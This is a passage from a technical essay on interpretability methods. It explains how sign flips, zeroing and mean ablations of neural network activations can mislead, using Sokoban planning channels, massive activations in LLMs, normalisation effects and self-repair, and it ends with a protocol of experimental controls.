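This copying step is close to an odd readout, because a positive neighbour raises a square's value and a negative neighbour lowers it. A simplified example shows why the value at the wall matters. Suppose four squares in a row each hold a planned move with a value of 0.8, and the fourth is next to a wall. At each step, every square's value is replaced by the average of that value and the value of the next square towards the wall, while the wall's value stays fixed. The table gives the result after three steps.

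| Value at the wall | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.9, unedited | 0.80 | 0.59 | -0.05 | -0.69 |
| 0, negatives zeroed | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9, absolute value | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With a negative wall, the plan disappears from the end backwards. With the wall at zero, it fades more slowly and never becomes negative. With a positive wall, the plan grows stronger, as if the path continued.

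Taufeeque and colleagues made the last of these edits in the real network. They designed a large level in which the search from the target first runs into a wall. Normally, the negative values there spread back, and the search finds another route to the box. When they replaced the negative values near the wall with their absolute values, the network kept the blocked path and planned to push the box through the wall.

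They then repeated the test on 512 levels, selecting moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had become negative. The edit counted as a success if it stopped this fall. It succeeded in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels (95% margin ±5.0 points) and 48.9% in the short-term channels (±3.3). Without the edit, the success rate would be zero, because the activation had fallen in every selected case.

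Negative values in the short-term channels also help the network choose between competing directions and avoid pushes that would make the puzzle unsolvable. A planned move can therefore lose activation for reasons unrelated to the neighbouring wall, which plausibly explains the lower figure.

This is strong evidence that the sign of the value at a wall affects whether the path survives, because the edit is local and causes the specific error that the proposed mechanism predicts. However, as in the simplified example, a positive value at the wall both removes the pruning signal and supports the plan. The result therefore doesn't show how quickly the plan would disappear if the wall had no influence.

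Zeroing the negative values on the same squares would answer that question. If the account is right, bad plans should last longer than in the unedited network but not as long as after the absolute-value edit. The agent should enter dead ends more often on levels that require backtracking, with much less effect on levels where the first route works.

Zeroing negative activations shouldn't remove every form of pruning. Path channels for different directions also compete through negative weights, so a strong positive value for "down" reduces the value for "right" on the same square. When Taufeeque and colleagues set these weights to zero in a test level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active. This competition doesn't need negative activations and mainly affects the short-term channels, so zeroing negative activations should have the clearest effect in the long-term channels.

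The experimenter would also have to check which sign each channel uses for its plans. Channel L0H14, for example, marks planned downward pushes with negative values. Zeroing its negatives would erase the plan and leave any pruning signal intact. The network's equations allow either convention, because each value in its hidden state is a product of two tanh functions:

$$h=\tanh(a)\,\tanh(s).$$

Here $a$ is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and $s$ is a stored value, so the sign symmetry of a tanh unit also applies to $h$. The exception is where the network takes the maximum over a whole map, because the maximum of $-h$ isn't the negative of the maximum of $h$. Recorded moves show which sign a channel uses, and the edit should then zero values of the opposite sign.

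Magnitude matters in these channels too. In one test level, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with all but the last two squares of each route planned. Both plans reached the target, but the longer one had a higher activation there and suppressed the shorter one. When they left three squares unplanned on the longer route and two on the shorter, the shorter one won.

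Both plans had the right sign, so the difference in strength determined the choice. Giving every planned move the same magnitude should remove the stronger plan's advantage. The choice would then depend on biases in the network's weights, such as a slight bias towards "down" over "right" when two plans are equally strong.

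## Controls for misleading results

Edits can give misleading results even when the formula is right and the test inputs are well chosen, for several reasons that each have their own control. Zero is not a neutral value for many channels, and an edit can shift a channel's average, change how the next layer rescales its input, or create activations that the network never produces on its own.

### When zero is not neutral

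Suppose a channel is always near 10, give or take 1. A flip sends it to about -10. The average squared displacement is $4(10^2+1^2)=404$, and 400 of that comes from the constant 10, which carries no information about the input. If the network then fails, it is probably because later layers depend on that constant. The experiment can't show that the network distinguishes positive from negative values, because this channel is never negative.

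Flipping about the mean $m$ avoids this problem:

$$c' = 2m-c.$$

Flipping a channel around its usual value $m$ replaces each activation $x$ with $2m - x$. With $m=10$, this turns 11 into 9 and 8 into 12. The flip tests whether later layers respond to the direction of the channel's deviation from $m$. The matching ablation sets the channel to $m$.

The clearest examples are massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest averaged 2,557 and -1,507 over 100 texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83.

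Setting just these activations to zero at one layer made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on their mean values and hardly at all on the variation around them. A plain flip would change an activation of 2,557 to -2,557, whereas a flip about the mean would typically move it by about 280.

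As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary-sized activations, which did no harm. But zeroing a value of 0.2 changes it about 13,000 times less than zeroing a value of 2,557, so this control matches the number of edits but not their size. Setting the large activations to their mean is more informative because it edits the same activations as the original zeroing.

Zeroing massive activations isn't always catastrophic. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives some of the WikiText perplexities they reported.

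| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

They found no clear way to predict which models would fail. They also computed separate means for the first token and for later tokens. If a channel is 2,557 at the first token and near zero at the other 4,095, its overall mean is about 0.6, so setting the first token's value to that mean would be almost the same as setting it to zero.

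### How massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through several models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes them into the residual stream. They stay there until the MLP in the 31st layer writes values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them. If someone flipped a value of 2,557 between these layers and the later MLP still wrote -2,557, the stream would end up with about -5,100 instead of 0.

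The first MLP produces such large values because its gate and linear branches both respond to the same direction in the input. For the affected tokens, the gate's pre-activations are large enough that SiLU returns them almost unchanged. The block then multiplies two numbers that both grow with the input's component along that direction, so its output grows with the square of that component. The first token reliably has a large component because it can attend only to itself, which makes the attention step a fixed linear map.

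Mao, Chen and colleagues dispute part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that SiLU behaved almost like the identity function in only one of their six models. They attribute the massive activations to a single channel in the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is channel 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of one random text and between -0.8 and 1.0 at the other tokens. When they fed the MLP random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two other channels.

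An approximation that fits the natural activation values can still give the wrong answer for a sign flip. In a product of two linear branches, reversing the whole input reverses both branches and leaves their product unchanged. With SiLU, the same reversal closes a gate that was wide open. Mao and colleagues prove that when one input channel becomes very large and positive, only neurons with a positive gate weight on that channel contribute to the leading term; a different set contributes when the channel becomes very negative. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron accounts for 99.98% of the squared coefficients on the positive side, so changing channel 894 from 8.8 to -8.8 should close that neuron's gate and prevent the usual massive activations.

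### Shifts in the average

Zeroing negative values raises a channel's average, from 0 to 0.40 for values drawn from a standard normal distribution. Like the offsets in Heist, this rise has the same effect as changing the next layer's constants, and the changes can add up across thousands of edited channels.

The experimenter can test this explanation by adding an offset of the same size (0.40 in the example) to every value. The complementary edit is $\max(c,0)-0.40$, which removes the differences among the negative values but keeps the original average. The offset accounts for 32% of the squared displacement caused by zeroing the negatives, and the complementary edit accounts for the other 68%. If the offset does nearly as much damage as zeroing the negatives, the shift in the average is probably the main cause.

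In a gated MLP, the experimenter has to measure the shift in the neuron's average activation after the gate and linear branches are multiplied. Zeroing the gate's negative outputs always raises the gate's average output, but the average activation may hardly change if the linear branch is positive about as often as it is negative. An offset matched to the gate's shift would then be the wrong control.

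### Changes in normalisation

Flipping one coordinate of the residual stream leaves RMSNorm's divisor unchanged but shifts the average that LayerNorm subtracts. Zeroing a coordinate makes RMSNorm's divisor smaller, which enlarges all the other coordinates. The table shows the results of both kinds of normalisation on a stream with four coordinates, without the trained scaling that usually follows.

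| Stream | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited: (5, 3, 1, 1) | (1.67, 1.00, 0.33, 0.33) | (1.51, 0.30, -0.90, -0.90) |
| First coordinate flipped: (-5, 3, 1, 1) | (-1.67, 1.00, 0.33, 0.33) | (-1.67, 1.00, 0.33, 0.33) |
| First coordinate zeroed: (0, 3, 1, 1) | (0, 1.81, 0.60, 0.60) | (-1.15, 1.61, -0.23, -0.23) |

Under RMSNorm, zeroing the first coordinate makes each of the others 81% larger. Under LayerNorm, flipping the first coordinate's sign also flips the signs of the last two, even though the experimenter did not edit them. In a real model with 4,096 coordinates, flipping a single value of 1 would move the average by 0.0005, while flipping a value of 2,557 would move it by 1.25.

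Massive activations make the effect extreme under RMSNorm as well. Suppose a stream of 4,096 coordinates contains 2,557 and -1,507, and the rest have a root mean square of 0.5. The divisor is about 46. Zeroing the two large values reduces it to 0.5, so every other coordinate reaches the next block more than 90 times larger than before. This rescaling may explain some of the damage that Sun, Chen and colleagues observed, and a plain flip wouldn't cause it because it leaves the divisor unchanged. A flip about a nonzero mean doesn't keep the divisor exactly constant, because it changes the coordinate's magnitude.

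To control for normalisation, the experimenter can store the divisor from the unedited run and reuse it in the edited run. For LayerNorm, the experimenter must also store and reuse the average. Any damage that disappears under this control came from the rescaling of other coordinates.

### Values that never occur naturally

Pre-activations and residual coordinates can usually take either sign, but the network may still never produce a particular value in a given context. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several replacement values for attention neurons, the numbers that a head computes just before its output matrix. Most of these neurons had values centred on zero, but some did not, and one neuron's distribution had two peaks, neither at zero.

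They replaced the activations of a random half of the neurons with zero, each neuron's mean, its most common value, or its value on a random input. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct. Ranges span the results for three kinds of random text. The image classifier ViT received random pixels instead.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | OPT 1.3B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
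| None | 60.1% | 55.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 41.8% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Random input | 18–27% | 26–30% | 16–25% | 39.3% |

Replacing a neuron's activation with any constant removes all the information in it. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore attribute the differences between constants to the separate harm of moving activations away from their usual values. The most common value did best in the three language models, but the gaps between constants were small. In ViT, the gaps were well within the variation between runs.

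Values from random inputs did far more damage, although a network had produced them all. Some extra damage was expected, because replacing a value with an independent draw from the same distribution doubles the average squared displacement compared with replacing it with the mean. The quadratic rule therefore predicts twice the increase in loss, but in Mistral the increase was five to seven times as large. The random texts differ from ordinary ones, and half of the neurons now carried signals about a text other than the model's input.

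Activation values that each occur naturally can also form a combination that does not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it.

They also built a small network in which such an edit gives the expected answer by the wrong route. The network has four input channels and three ReLU units, and it reports class A if any unit is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or the second unit. The third unit computes

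$$\max(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4,\,0),$$

which is zero on every natural input. To turn class B into class A, they added the difference between the two classes' average activations. One class B input changed from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5). The network now reported class A, but only because the third unit output 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the edit had reproduced the normal mechanism.

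The fourth channel's new value of -0.5 causes the problem, because that channel is never negative on natural inputs. Changing the value to 0 brings the third unit back to 0, and the network no longer outputs class A. Flips and offsets easily create values that a channel never takes on natural inputs. One control is to find the later units that are active only under the edit and hold them at zero. If the effect disappears, it depended on a route that the network doesn't normally use.

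Unnatural activation values can be harmless. Grant and colleagues describe a readout that uses only the signs of some channels, so an edit can combine magnitudes that never occur together without affecting the output. This is the result an experimenter hopes to see after replacing magnitudes. But an edit that is harmless in one context can change the output in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several contexts and reporting how far the edited activations depart from natural ones.

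*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for Gemma 3. The cosine between edited and unedited activations was above 0.99, and the ratio of their lengths was between 0.91 and 1.10. For pairs of unedited activations, the middle 90% of cosines ran from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11. The edited length ratios are within this natural range, but the cosines may not be, because a value just above 0.99 would fall below 0.997.

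The cosine between the original and edited activations can also stay high after a large edit if all activations share a large constant component. Suppose every activation vector has a constant part of length 100 and a varying part of length 5 at right angles to it. Reversing the varying part still leaves a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting the average activation from both vectors before computing the cosine gives -1 instead.

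### Compensation by later layers

Later layers often offset part of an edit, an effect called self-repair, so removing an important component does less damage than expected. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of self-repair isn't a reaction to damage, because the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal.

They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons along the line between their values on the two partners:

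$$c(\lambda)=m+\lambda(c-m),$$

where $m$ is the midpoint. At $\lambda=1$ the neuron is unedited, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the partners, and at -1 it has the partner's value. The last case is a flip about the midpoint.

At each step, they measured how much other components contributed to the correct answer. For 68 of the 81 components that the core could influence, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with $\lambda$. For 52 of those 68, it rose as the core's signal fell. For example, if such a component contributes $1-3\lambda$, it contributes -2 in the unedited model ($\lambda=1$), 1 when the core's signal is removed ($\lambda=0$), and 4 after the flip ($\lambda=-1$). The component responds to the core in the same way throughout, but an experimenter who tried only the ablation would see it as starting to help when the core fails.

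Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at 1, 0 and -1 and tested them at 0.5 and -0.5. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation there. The evidence comes from a single task and from components chosen because their output weights favoured or opposed words related to truth, so the share of opposing components may not be typical. They also can't rule out that other components switch on only after damage.

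Layers also oppose each other without any edit, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan showed by measuring closed gates. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this opposition between adjacent layers in five of seven model families. The average cosine between their contributions was about -0.2, and the reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution.

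Proportional compensation makes every edit look weaker but doesn't favour flips over ablations. If the next layer cancels 30% of any change, an ablation's displacement of 3 becomes 2.1 and a flip's displacement of 6 becomes 4.2. The flip still has twice the displacement and, under the quadratic rule, does four times the damage. Compensation distorts the comparison only if it levels off or begins at a threshold.

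Whether later layers can compensate for an edit depends on where the edit is. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped single layers in models that make predictions from tables of data, and measured how well each later layer's activations could predict the answer. Performance dropped and then recovered after a skip in the middle or late layers, but mostly did not recover after an early skip.

The same layer-by-layer measurement works for a flip. A drop followed by a recovery suggests compensation, whereas no drop at any layer suggests that the edited signal was never important. Another control is to hold selected later components at their unedited outputs, much as Göring and colleagues enforced stored signs. If the edit does more damage with a component held fixed, that component was compensating. Holding every later layer fixed would also block the network's normal use of the channel.

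### Opposite effects on different inputs

A channel can carry several features, and an edit can help on some inputs while harming others. Suppose a channel's value is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, and later layers produce the answer "true" when it is above 4. Both values are on the correct side of 4 by a margin of 1. The table shows how three edits change this margin.

| Edit | True statements | False statements | Average change |
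|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 4 | from 1 to 0 | from 1 to 0 | -1 |
| Set to 0 | from 1 to -4 | from 1 to 4 | -1 |
| Flip about 4 | from 1 to -1 | from 1 to -1 | -2 |

The first two edits have the same average effect, but setting the channel to 4 removes the information, while setting it to 0 makes the network answer "false" to everything, with four times the usual margin. Results for each class show this difference.

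Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight-line rule also needed separate constants for true and false statements. With these and a shared slope, it predicted held-out results well. Its predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing the average when both classes shared one constant.

An edit with little effect on average can still have a large effect on individual inputs. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced a core neuron with its mean over the dataset, the average $\lambda$ was close to zero, but $|\lambda|$ reached 5.1 for some pairs. In those pairs, the neuron's values on the two partners were close together, so a small absolute change was several times the difference between them. The distribution of effects within each class therefore matters as well as the average.

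### A protocol

The first control is to plot the channel's values at the exact point of the planned edit, separately for each class of input and, in a language model, for the first token. The plot shows whether the channel changes sign and where its neutral value might be. If there are two peaks, the midpoint between them may be a better centre than the mean. For example, if 90% of values are 2 and 10% are 6, the mean is 2.4, and flipping about it would change 6 to -1.2. Flipping about the midpoint, 4, would swap the two peaks.

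The next step is to replace $c$ with $m+k(c-m)$ and lower $k$ in steps from 1 through 0 to -1, once with $m=0$, to test the sign itself, and once with $m$ set to the neutral value from the plot. The shape of the resulting curve is more informative than its two ends. The table gives the average squared change in output for the earlier example, a channel with values of -2, -1, 0.5 and 3, with $m=0$.

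| Readout | $k=0.5$ | $k=0$ | $k=-0.5$ | $k=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0.89 | 3.56 | 8.02 | 14.25 |
| $\max(c,0)$ | 0.58 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 3.56 |
| $\lvert c\rvert$ | 0.89 | 3.56 | 0.89 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{sign}(c)$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The effect on a linear readout keeps growing faster, while $|c|$ recovers completely once the sign has reversed. The sign readout doesn't change until $k$ reaches zero. Real curves will be less clean, particularly if the loss is already high at $k=0$.

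The sweep usually leaves two or three candidate readouts, which the right pair of edits can separate. For example, a flip and a magnitude replacement separate $|c|$ from $\mathrm{sign}(c)$. If one of the edits zeroes negatives, a control should add an offset that shifts the average by the same amount. Edits in the residual stream should be repeated with the stored normalisation values.

The next controls are two sets of random edits. The first moves the activations as far as the real edit does, in the same layer and on the same inputs, as in Kousar and Zia's shuffled controls. The second does as much overall damage as the real edit, as in Kong and colleagues' perplexity-matched control. Each set needs several random draws, since a single draw may hit an important channel by chance.

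Finally, the test set should include inputs for which the remaining hypotheses make different predictions. For example, one hypothesis might be that later layers use the channel's sign, and another that they only check whether its value exceeds 1. Both predict the same responses to -2 and 3, so such values can't distinguish them. An input on which the channel is 0.5 can, because 0.5 is positive but below 1. Replacing 0.5 with 3 from another input should change the output only if later layers use the threshold, while replacing it with -2 should change the output only if they use the sign.
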